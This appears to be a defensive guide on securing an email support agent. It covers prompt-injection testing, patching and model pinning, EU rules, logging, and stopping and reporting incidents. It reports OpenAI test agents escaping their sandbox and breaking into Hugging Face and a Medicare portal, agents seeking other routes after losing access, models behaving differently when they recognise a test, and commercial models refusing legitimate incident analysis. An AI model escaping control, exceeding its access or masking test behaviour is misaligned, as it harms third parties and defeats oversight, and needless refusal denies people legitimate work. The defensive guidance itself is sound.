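| Hostile text: model tries to obey it | 300 at each of five entry points | No more than six at any entry point |
| Hostile text: data reaches a stranger, or the agent pays a refund that the rules forbid | The same 1,500 runs | None |
| Forbidden requests sent without the model | Every request on the list | All refused |
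| Model's behaviour after a refusal | 100 runs | Never reaches the forbidden result by another route |

The pass marks are a judgement, and an agent that handled larger sums would need stricter ones. Tests of ordinary code allow no failures, because even one forbidden refund that goes through is a bug somebody can fix. Tests of the model allow some because the shop can't make it perfect. Six failures in 300 is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 4%, which would be reckless to accept if the model were the only thing protecting the customer database from strangers.

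If the agent fails, the engineers should find the cause before they test again, and the new test should include attacks they have not seen. Otherwise they may only reword the standing instructions until the agent resists the emails already used in the test. Repeating the test until the agent passes is no better, because it can pass by chance. An agent with a true attack success rate of 3% at one entry point has about a one-in-five chance of meeting the mark of six in any single run, and about a two-in-three chance of meeting it at least once in five runs.

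### Changes that call for a new test

A test result belongs to one combination of parts, and five kinds of change should prompt a new test.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model falls for different attacks or reads the refund rules differently | Everything |
| Standing instructions (the prompt) | A sentence meant to make the agent kinder also makes it easier to fool | Ordinary emails and hostile text |
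| Tool, including its description | A new function can move money, or a new description steers the model | Requests to that tool, hostile text in its results, and ordinary emails that use it |
| Permission | An attack that used to be harmless now reaches something valuable | All forbidden requests, and attacks aimed at the new access |
| Memory source | Strangers' text enters by a new route | Hostile text through that source, with a second run that reads the saved note |

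New model versions will probably be the most frequent reason to retest an agent. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 system card on 1 September 2026 and announced the model's successor ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A newer model can be better in one respect and worse in another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

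The model that answers may not be the one the operator chose. In Anthropic's products, a safety filter can redirect a request from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. If the shop's supplier also redirects requests, the test log should record which model produced each output.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes more trials than people tend to expect. Suppose the model obeys hostile text in four of 200 trials (2%) before an update and in 11 of 200 (5.5%) after it. If the update had changed nothing, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 11% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result does not settle whether the agent got worse, nor does it show that the update is harmless.

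If those rates are true, the shop would need roughly 500 trials of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. It should fix that number in advance, because adding trials until the result crosses the threshold makes false alarms more likely. The trials should also use many different attacks. Running ten attacks 50 times each gives 500 results, but they may contain little more information than ten results would. Until the question is settled, the shop can keep using the old version if it is still available.

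Attackers' methods change even when the agent does not, so the shop should also repeat the hostile tests regularly, perhaps every three months, with new attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them too easily for the results to be informative.

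### Models that recognise a test

Test results that involve the model are reliable only if it behaves the same way in the test as it does at work. OpenAI lists "evaluation awareness" among the limits of its own alignment tests, and it checks models' written reasoning for signs that they are thinking about being graded or monitored. If the support agent is more careful with emails that look like a test, the measured failure rate will be too low.

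The shop can make the test harder for the model to recognise by giving its invented customers believable names, orders and spelling mistakes, and by scattering the hostile emails among ordinary ones. It can't be certain that this has worked. The requests the engineer sends straight to the tools don't have this problem, because no model is involved.

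## Patching an agent and the software around it

Suppose a test shows that the support agent sometimes sends one customer another customer's address. If the cause is a bug in the harness, an engineer can fix it permanently, perhaps the same day. But if the model followed instructions in a stranger's email, no permanent fix exists, and the shop has to limit the damage instead. The shop therefore needs to know which layer a flaw is in before repairing it.

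The table covers seven layers. "System prompt" is the developers' name for the standing instructions that the harness sends with every email.

| Layer | Who can change it | Where a report goes, and its number | Is there a real patch? | How to undo a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The shop's engineers | The shop; no public number, since nobody else runs this code | Yes | Reinstall the previous version |
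| Libraries | Outside maintainers publish a new version and the shop installs it | The maintainers; usually a public number | Usually, unless the maintainers have stopped supporting that version | Return to the earlier version, which brings the old flaw back |
| Payment company's tool server | The payment company | The payment company; often no public number | Yes, on the payment company's side | Only the payment company can; the shop can switch the tool off |
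| Model | The AI company | The AI company; rarely a number | Not for prompt injection | Return to the previous version while it still exists |
| System prompt | The shop's engineers | The shop; no number | No, because the wording only guides the model | Restore the earlier text |
| Memory | The agent at every run; engineers can edit or delete notes | The shop; no number | Partly: deleting a planted note removes it, but preventing the next one takes a change to the harness | Restore a dated copy |
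| Permissions | The shop, in each connected system | The shop; no number | Yes | Restore the settings in the register and cancel any tokens issued in the meantime |

### How a flaw gets a number

A researcher who finds a flaw in a library normally reports it privately to the maintainers, who confirm it, prepare a fix and obtain an identifier from the CVE programme, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. When they release the fix, they publish an advisory listing the affected versions, which scanning tools can then look for on a company's servers. One flaw may have several identifiers. For example, a PHP vulnerability from October 2026 is CVE-2026-109618 in the CVE catalogue and GHSA-w8hw-w9fx-j79w on GitHub.

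ETSI requires operators as well as developers to publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The shop should provide a separate contact for these reports that reaches a person, so that a customer who discovers the support agent leaking addresses doesn't have to report it to the agent.

Flaws in a model's behaviour fit this system badly. EchoLeak received a CVE number because it was a specific defect in a named product, but a phrase that persuades a model to issue refunds usually has no list of affected versions. A scanner could therefore report no known vulnerabilities in the support agent even though anyone could still attempt a prompt injection. The shop should record such weaknesses in its own register, each with the measures that limit it and a date for the next review.

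### Harness, libraries and tool servers

These three layers are ordinary code, so the usual methods work. The shop's engineers can keep a lock file, which fixes the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries depend on. With one, the malicious version of postmark-mcp would have replaced a clean version only if someone chose to install it.

A lock file also keeps out security fixes, so somebody has to watch for advisories. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) recommends using a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, to find the affected ones. It suggests ranking the flaws by how much harm they could do, how easily an outsider can reach the system and how easy they are to exploit. A flaw in the library that opens strangers' attachments would rank near the top.

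Installing new versions is also risky, because attackers have used malware such as Shai-Hulud to compromise major open-source packages. The shop could wait a week before installing routine updates, but install security fixes as soon as it has read the advisory and tested them.

The payment company can fix its tool server for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. But a bad update can also break the tool for all of them, and the shop can't reinstall the previous version. The shop can only disable the tool and have staff issue refunds by hand.

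ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". For an agent, that means the set of parts that passed testing together: the harness, libraries, model version, system prompt, permissions and a copy of the memory. Restoring only one part may not work if, for example, the old harness can't read notes that the new one saved. Restoring the full set also doesn't undo refunds the agent has paid or emails it has sent.

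### System prompt, memory and permissions

An engineer can change the system prompt in a minute, and the change takes effect with the next email, so it is tempting to handle every complaint by adding a sentence. After a year, nobody may remember why the prompt includes an instruction to believe customers who mention a courier's name. ETSI recommends that developers keep a log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how a system works. The shop's log could record the old text, the new text, the author and the reason.

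Memory is harder to repair than code because it has no clean release to return to. If the shop finds a planted note about a special exemption, it has to find everything else that came from the same email, which it can do only if the harness saved the source of each note. Otherwise its best option may be to restore a copy from before the attack and lose the genuine notes made since.

Permissions are the most dependable layer to change, because narrowing a key's permissions blocks the excluded actions whatever the model outputs. Engineers who widen a permission during an outage should set a date for narrowing it again. They should also check whether existing tokens keep their old permissions until the tokens expire.

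### Retraining and filters

Suppose the attachment library reserves 1,000 bytes of memory for a file's title, and a longer title overwrites the memory after it. The maintainers add a line of code that rejects longer titles. That line stops every oversized title, including those in attacks nobody has thought of yet, and an engineer can read the line and see why it works.

Retraining a model involves no such line. The AI company collects injection attempts and adjusts the model's numbers until the model is more likely to ignore them, which also makes it better at resisting similar attacks. But the model still can't firmly separate instructions from data, so some other wording may succeed. Nobody can test every email a stranger could write, and there is no known way to prove that none of them would work.

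A filter that scans emails before they reach the model has the same limitation, because it is usually another model or a list of patterns and misses some attacks. If 1% of attack emails succeed without a filter and the filter stops 95% of those, the success rate falls to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. An attacker who sends 1,000 different emails still has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9995^1000), if the attempts are independent. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also block more emails from real customers. If the shop receives 400 emails a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, it holds up two customers a day.

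Both measures are worth having, but they are mitigations, so the shop's register should still list prompt injection as an open vulnerability after a model upgrade. If someone marks it as fixed, someone else may reasonably ask why the agent still needs a $200 cap. ETSI similarly tells developers and operators that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

### Pinning a model version

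AI companies often offer a model under two kinds of name. A fixed name, usually with a date or version number, refers to one specific version, and using it is called pinning. An alias refers to whichever version the company currently prefers.

The main argument for pinning is that the shop's test results continue to apply. With an alias, the agent that passed its tests in November could be running on a different model in December, and the shop might learn of the change only when its refund totals shifted. Suppliers also release faulty updates. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. A refund agent with that fault might be too quick to believe customers who plead hardship.

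The argument for automatic updates is that newer models have generally been better at resisting prompt injection. An organization that pins a version and forgets about it keeps the weaker model and faces a larger, riskier change when it has to upgrade.

For an agent that handles money, it is probably better to pin the model version and set a deadline, such as 30 days, for testing each new one. The shop can send copies of real emails to the new model with its tools disconnected and compare its choices with the old model's. If the results are good and the new version passes the full retest, the shop can give it 5% of the emails for a few days and then the rest. ETSI recommends that developers help operators test new versions by offering preview access and versioned interfaces.

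Even with pinning, the AI company may change the filters around the model or the software that runs it, or redirect some requests to another model, and it may not announce these changes. The shop can look for them by running the agent on the same 50 test emails every morning. If the agent normally gets 95% right, it will make seven or more mistakes on about 1.2% of mornings, or roughly once every three months. If its accuracy drops to 85%, it will do so on about 64% of mornings, so an alarm set at seven mistakes would probably go off within two days of the drop. These figures treat the 50 results as independent, which is only roughly true. Some of the test emails should contain attacks, because otherwise the check would miss a change that affects only how the agent handles attacks.

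Eventually the AI company will withdraw the pinned version. Suppose it gives 60 days' notice and a full retest takes two weeks. If the first replacement fails and the engineers spend a week adjusting the harness before a second retest, the process takes 35 days. The shop has enough time if it starts immediately, but not if the notice sits unread in a former employee's inbox for a month. After the withdrawal date, the shop cannot go back to the old model, so it needs another fallback, such as sending all refunds to staff.

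A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the same version indefinitely. It then has to patch the software that runs the model, and the model won't become more resistant to attack unless the company changes the model itself.

### Seventeen days of exposure

Suppose a researcher discloses a flaw in the attachment library that lets a specially crafted file run commands on the server. The maintainers need two days to release a fix. The shop takes five days to test it and another ten to install it everywhere, because the website and the warehouse software use the same library. The shop therefore patches the last copy 17 days after the flaw became public.

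The shop could instead configure the harness on day 0 to discard attachments unopened. That closes the hole in the support agent immediately, but the agent can no longer see photographs of broken kettles. If 60 of the 400 daily emails have attachments and a support worker spends five minutes on each, that adds five hours of work a day, which costs $125 at $25 an hour.

| Plan | Days the support agent is exposed | Cost |
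|---|---|---|
| Patch in the usual order, with the agent last | 17 | No extra work unless someone attacks |
| Discard attachments from day 0 and patch in the usual order | 0 | 85 hours, or $2,125 |
| Discard attachments from day 0 and patch the agent first, on day 8 | 0 | 40 hours, or $1,000 |
| Keep opening attachments, test for one day and patch the agent on day 3 | 3 | A greater chance of installing a faulty update |

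The third plan looks best here. If a break-in would cost the shop $100,000, paying $125 a day is worthwhile whenever the daily chance of a successful attack is above 1 in 800. The chance could easily be higher for a published flaw in a program that opens strangers' files.

Discarding attachments protects only the support agent. The website and the warehouse software remain vulnerable until somebody patches them or turns off the same feature. The support workers also need a safe way to view the photographs, because a program on their computers may use the same library. Some flaws can't be avoided by disabling a single tool. If the bug is in the part of the harness that reads every email, the shop has to stop the whole agent or accept the risk.

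The count of 17 days starts when the flaw becomes public, although an attacker may have found it earlier.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 attackers had such a head start with PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The shop's website may well run on it. Two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server (remote code execution, or RCE) without logging in.

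The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a flaw whose first signs a developer saw in 2024. When a request ran out of memory at an unlucky point, half-finished data could stay behind, and PHP might later use it as if it were complete. Nobody had a working attack, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree, so work on a fix stalled repeatedly, a delay the PHP Foundation calls "a structural failure".

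AI-assisted research ended the delay. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. If two teams can find a flaw at about the same time, attackers may find it too. The fix became the foundation's top priority, and the PHP project released it on 21 October, 71 days after the reports.

By then other people knew about the flaws. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October. It is unclear how the attacker learned of them. Details leaked on 20 October, and organisations including French public bodies and the University of Vienna took their websites offline until they could install the fix. Cloudflare's chief executive said the company saw thousands of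 attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and later millions.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed. With an up-to-date register, they would already have known whether they ran PHP. Operators with PHP 8.1 or older had to move to a newer version, because the project no longer supports those versions and released no fix for them.

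Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction. The expected wave of break-ins did not come in the first days. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the decision to give large hosting companies the fix early, and adds that the flaws were hard to exploit. Cloudflare's count of millions of attempts also gives little indication of how many sites were compromised, since it doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

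But by 27 October, CISA and security researchers had confirmed some successful attacks (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). From 30 October, attackers combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to break into unpatched Check Point security gateways (Jones, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways*). They used data-destroying malware against Israeli organisations. A second wave began on 2 November and hit organisations around the world, but did not use that malware.

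The urgency therefore seems justified, even if some predictions were too dire. The emergency work may partly explain the quiet first week, though nobody can say how much. An operator that took 15 days to test and install the fix would have finished on 5 November, after both waves had begun.

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because the PHP2Shell fix was incomplete.

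PHP2Shell fits a more general warning. NCSC New Zealand wrote in June that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, leaving less time to patch, and that organisations should assume attackers will get in. AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, but it creates work for maintainers. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 numbered vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

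### The outages of November 2026

Faster patching can cause new faults. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. But organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching.

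In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials similarly warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. One attributed outage and some expert opinion can't show how often this happens, and they don't justify leaving a known flaw unpatched for weeks.

They are a reason to keep some testing even in an emergency. Disabling the affected tool helps too, because it removes most of the pressure to rush. While the harness discards attachments, the shop can spend five days testing the fix without leaving the support agent exposed. It can then install the fix on one server, watch it for a few hours and continue with the others. It should also rehearse going back to the previous version, since an untested rollback may fail when the shop needs it.

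### What ETSI requires for updates

ETSI's standard requires developers to supply security updates "where possible". If an update is not possible, they must have contingency plans and other ways to reduce the risk. For prompt injection, that could mean a filter, a warning to operators and a way to disable the affected feature.

Operators must tell end-users before updating a model, and must explain security-relevant updates in terms they can understand. The shop could put a short notice on its help page and brief its support workers on what will change. Both operators and developers must also re-evaluate any released model they intend to use, rather than rely only on the AI company's results.

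ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major system update as a new version and test its security again. The standard does not define "major", so an operator should decide in advance which changes count. It also sets no deadline for releasing a patch and no minimum period for which a developer must keep releasing them.

### Support periods and deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act

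The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets a minimum support period for "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. Makers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Security updates must normally be free, and buyers must be able to see when support ends.

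AI companies replace models every few months, so a vendor whose product depends on a rented model will probably have to change models several times within a five-year support period. Under the Act, a software maker may fix only the latest version if customers can move to it free of charge and without spending more on their own systems. Under the same law, makers should also separate security updates from new features where technically feasible. This is easy enough for a software library but harder for a model, because a new version usually changes the model's security and general behaviour together.

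The Act came into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including security requirements and support periods |

The reporting duty is therefore already in force, and covers products already on the market when it began. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's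 cybersecurity agency.

PHP2Shell appeared about six weeks after this duty began. If a company sold a product containing PHP in the EU and learned on a Friday evening that attackers were using the flaw against that product, it had until Saturday evening to send the early warning.

### Which agents count as products

The Act was not written specifically for agents, so its effect depends on how a supplier delivers one.

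| Arrangement | Is it a product under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Agent app or browser extension that a company sells for customers to install | Yes |
| Harness sold as a download | Yes |
| Agent that customers use only through a website | Probably not, because it is a service |
| Model rented over the internet | Probably not on its own |
| Agent that a company builds and runs only for itself | No, because the company does not supply it to anyone |
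| Free open-source agent | Not if its supply is outside any commercial activity; an organisation that supports it for commercial use may have lighter duties as a "steward" |

The Act still covers a hosted service as part of a product if the product's maker designed the service, or is responsible for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The support agent, which only answers email, is probably outside the Act. If the shop released a phone app in the EU with a support chat that relied on the agent, the app would probably be a product and the agent part of it.

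It is less clear how the Act applies to an installed agent that relies on another company's model. The agent's vendor did not design the model service, so the service may not count as part of the vendor's product. The vendor must still take care when choosing outside components and report any vulnerability it finds in one to whoever maintains it. Providers of services outside the Act may have security duties under the NIS2 directive, an EU law that covers cloud providers among others.

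How the Act will treat prompt injection is also uncertain. From December 2027, makers must not put products on the market with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". A literal reading could exclude almost any agent that processes strangers' text. But the requirement depends on the maker's own risk assessment, so regulators may accept an agent whose other limits keep the possible harm small. Under the reporting duty, a vendor might also have to decide within 24 hours whether one fraudulent refund email counts as exploitation of a vulnerability.

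## Detecting, stopping and reporting an incident

To decide whether a fraudulent refund email was an attack, investigators need a record of what the shop's agent read and what it did next. The shop must start keeping that record before an incident, because staff can't reconstruct the model's input from memory and running the same email again may produce a different action.

### What to log

Suppose the finance team finds a $48 refund that nobody can explain. An engineer should be able to trace it to a person, an agent, a tool and an input. The log entry might look like this:

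| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 2 December 2026, 14:02:11 UTC |
| Run | 88213, repeated in every entry for this email |
| Started by | Incoming email (for a sub-agent, the number of the run that started it) |
| Agent | Support agent, with the versions of its harness, model and system prompt |
| Person | The customer on order 7316; no support worker approved it |
| Input | Email 5501, order record 7316, and memory note 902 with the email it came from |
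| Tool and request | Refund tool: $48 to the original card |
| Credential | Identifier of the payment key, never the key itself |
| Checks | All passed |
| Result | Paid, with the payment company's reference number |

The shop should also save the full text of the model's input and output under the run number. If note 902 turns out to have been planted, the engineer can then search for every other run that included it.

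The log records which texts were in the model's input, but not which of them caused the refund. To find out, the engineer can disconnect the tools and run the saved input 20 times with the suspicious note and 20 times without it. If the agent tries to issue the refund in 18 of the runs with the note and one of the runs without it, the note is very probably the cause. The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence, because the model would compose it after the fact, possibly with the planted text still in its input.

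The agent must not be able to alter its own log. The harness can send each entry to a separate service that accepts new entries but blocks changes to existing ones. The log will still omit actions that happen outside the harness, such as the copying inside postmark-mcp. The shop should therefore compare its log every night with the payment company's list of refunds and the email provider's list of sent messages.

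ASD's ACSC and its partners treat accountability as a separate category of risk for agents. According to Haunted Lighthouse (2026), they warn that agents' logs tend to be repetitive and loosely structured, partly because the model's chains of reasoning are long. Short, fixed fields like those above make the log searchable, and the engineer can open the full text when needed. The shop should restrict who can read that text because it contains customers' emails.

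### When to stop the agent

Some signals have so few innocent explanations that the shop should stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. For others, it should switch off the riskiest tool while it takes a quick look.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A refund at the payment company with no matching log entry | Stop at once |
| The agent's credential in use from an unfamiliar address | Stop at once |
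| A lookup of a decoy record, an invented customer whom no genuine email mentions | Stop at once |
| A change to the system prompt or permissions that no engineer made | Stop at once |
| A customer who reports receiving someone else's details | Stop at once |
| Log entries cease while the agent is still sending email | Stop at once |
| Twice the usual number of refunds in a day | Switch off refunds and investigate |
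| Many refused tool calls in one run | Pause that run and read the email |

If the agent normally pays 12 refunds a day and refund requests arrive independently, it will reach 24 in a day by chance about once every two years. An alarm set at 24 would go off more often than that if faulty products, such as a bad batch of kettles, led many customers to request refunds at once.

If a false alarm stops the shop's agent for an hour, answering the emails by hand costs only about $35, since about 17 arrive and a support worker needs roughly five minutes for each. But stopping an agent halfway through scheduling medicine deliveries could do harm, so its operator needs a manual procedure ready before anyone switches it off.

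Someone also has to decide what happens if the investigation takes a long time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that responders to the company's most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The shop could adopt the same rule.

### The stopping order

| Step | What the shop does | Why it comes here |
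|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt the process | Freezes the harness without deleting anything, and turns off automatic deletion of logs | It takes seconds and stops a misled agent from doing more |
| 2. Revoke credentials | Cancels all four at the services that issued them, along with any tokens | A thief who copied the keys does not need the harness |
| 3. Cut connections | Blocks the server's traffic, except the engineers' own access | Other malicious code on the server may still be running |
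| 4. Find sub-agents and scheduled jobs | Searches the server, the hosting account and the logs for anything the agent started | These may have their own keys, and a nightly job could restart the harness |
| 5. Preserve logs and memory | Copies the disk, memory notes and logs, and asks suppliers to keep theirs | The next step overwrites the evidence |
| 6. Restore a known good state | Reinstalls the tested versions, loads clean memory and issues new credentials | By now the shop should know how the attacker got in |

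Engineers halt the agent before revoking its access because an agent that loses access while it is still running may look for another way to finish its task, as OpenAI's models sometimes did in tests. They have to revoke access at the payment company, the email provider and the shop's own systems, because the thief's copy of a key still works if an engineer only deletes the key from the server.

Two people can do the first two steps at the same time. If the alarm concerns a stolen key and the agent seems to be behaving normally, the shop should revoke the key first, because halting the harness would not stop the thief from using it. If evidence will disappear within the hour, the shop should save it before reaching step five.

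The support agent isn't supposed to have any sub-agents (agents that another agent starts). The shop should still search for them and for scheduled tasks, because an attacker who ran commands on the server could have scheduled a task to reopen the connection at midnight.

### A 60-minute token after its renewal is blocked

Many services give a program an access token, which opens the service for a limited time, often 60 minutes, and a refresh token, which the program uses to get the next access token. Blocking renewal cancels the refresh token but not the current access token. Services often verify an access token's signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer whether it has been cancelled, in which case even a cancelled token works until it expires.

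Suppose the shop's email provider works this way:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The harness receives a 60-minute access token for the mailbox |
| 14:05 | An attacker copies the token |
| 14:10 | An engineer halts the harness and blocks renewal |
| 15:00 | The token expires |

The attacker can still read the mailbox for 50 minutes after the engineer appears to have shut them out. At ten emails a second, they could copy 30,000 emails in that time. If the harness had renewed its token just before the engineer acted, the attacker would have had almost the full hour. Cutting the server's connections does not stop the attacker, who is using another computer.

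The engineer therefore has to revoke the access token itself, and the email provider has to check for revoked tokens at each request. If the provider doesn't offer this, the shop can suspend the whole mailbox account or ask for tokens that expire sooner.

The shop can measure this delay in a drill. An engineer keeps a copy of a valid token, carries out the stopping procedure and tries the copy every minute until the service refuses it. The measured delay belongs in the register next to the credential.

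### The NCSC's interim advice

On 20 August 2026, the UK's NCSC published interim advice for organisations that build or run agents. The agency urged organisations to limit the agents' access, monitor their activity and keep the ability to shut them down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

Several incidents prompted the advice. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes a government-backed assessment in July that found agents had taken autonomous actions involving real people or organisations 19 times across 10 evaluation runs. In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply chain attack on an open-source project. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm.

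The NCSC starts with how much autonomy the agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists its three levels of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. The more freely an agent acts, the stronger its controls must be. The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity and run in a sandbox, and it tells organisations not to rely on the model's built-in safety features.

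A shutdown switch needs someone authorised to use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that earlier NCSC guidance told organisations to decide before deployment who monitors an agent, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The shop should give the authority to stop the agent to whoever is on duty, including the support worker on the night shift. The switch should run on a machine that the agent can't reach, and it should revoke tokens as well as halt the harness, because an unrevoked token could still work an hour later.

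Mascellino reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. As of early December 2026, the NCSC does not appear to have published that guidance, so the August advice is still current.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being evaluated for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Secondary accounts disagree on some dates, so the companies' own statements are the better source.

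| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent with internet access it should not have |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected system; agents regain internet access |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's servers |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and responds |
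| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads it to start stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly identifies its models as the source |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings and the changes it is making |

Neither company gives an exact day for containment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, places detection "earlier this week". By that Thursday, the company had closed the flaws that let the intruder in, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and reported the incident to the police. The disclosure also says the intruder spread through the company's systems over a weekend, which matches OpenAI's dates of 11 and 12 July.

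Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but only the agents' operator could stop the agents, and Hugging Face did not know who that was. The agents kept going at OpenAI for at least three more days, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research machines.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. It acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. After they removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests, agents regained internet access almost immediately. This is a good argument for leaving restoration until last, because a clean system offers little protection if the same agents return to it and the same opening is still there.

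To work out what had happened, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because the logs contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, and advises others to have such a model ready. A small organisation could instead arrange in advance for an outside incident-response firm to do this analysis.

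The search for victims also continued after the main one was known. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used exposed credentials on four accounts at four other services during the incident. It said it would notify the owners and that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model mainly responsible.

### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluation runs that use tools. The monitors check for signs of dangerous or unwanted behaviour and automatically page researchers and security engineers when they detect any. OpenAI already had such monitors, but they did not run on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

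OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would perform in an unfamiliar one.

The company is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It plans to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Other changes include more isolated sandboxes and a hold on its largest planned training run of this kind. The escalation rules are probably the most useful for an ordinary operator, because they cost little and address how the warning went astray in May.

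### The Medicare portal breach

The review that followed the Hugging Face incident found an earlier one. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it got into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials.

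Reports date the breach to either 18 or 19 June. Both dates are right, because it happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in UTC. An investigator comparing two companies' logs could easily misdate an event by a day for the same reason, so every entry in the shop's log should use UTC.

Documents that the government tabled in parliament show where the time went:

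| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, which existed by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time somebody at the agency looked at it | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | 9 days |

The first delay came from a failure to detect the breach. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented publicly on the Hugging Face incident on 24 July, apparently neither it nor OpenAI's security team knew that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier. OpenAI could find the breach later only because it had kept records of old runs, which an operator that deletes its logs after 30 days would not have had.

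OpenAI chose the second delay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. While OpenAI waited, the portal's owner had no reason to look for the flaw.

OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and, according to Bot Mutiny, first contacted OpenAI for details a week later. A phone call to the agency's security team would probably have saved days.

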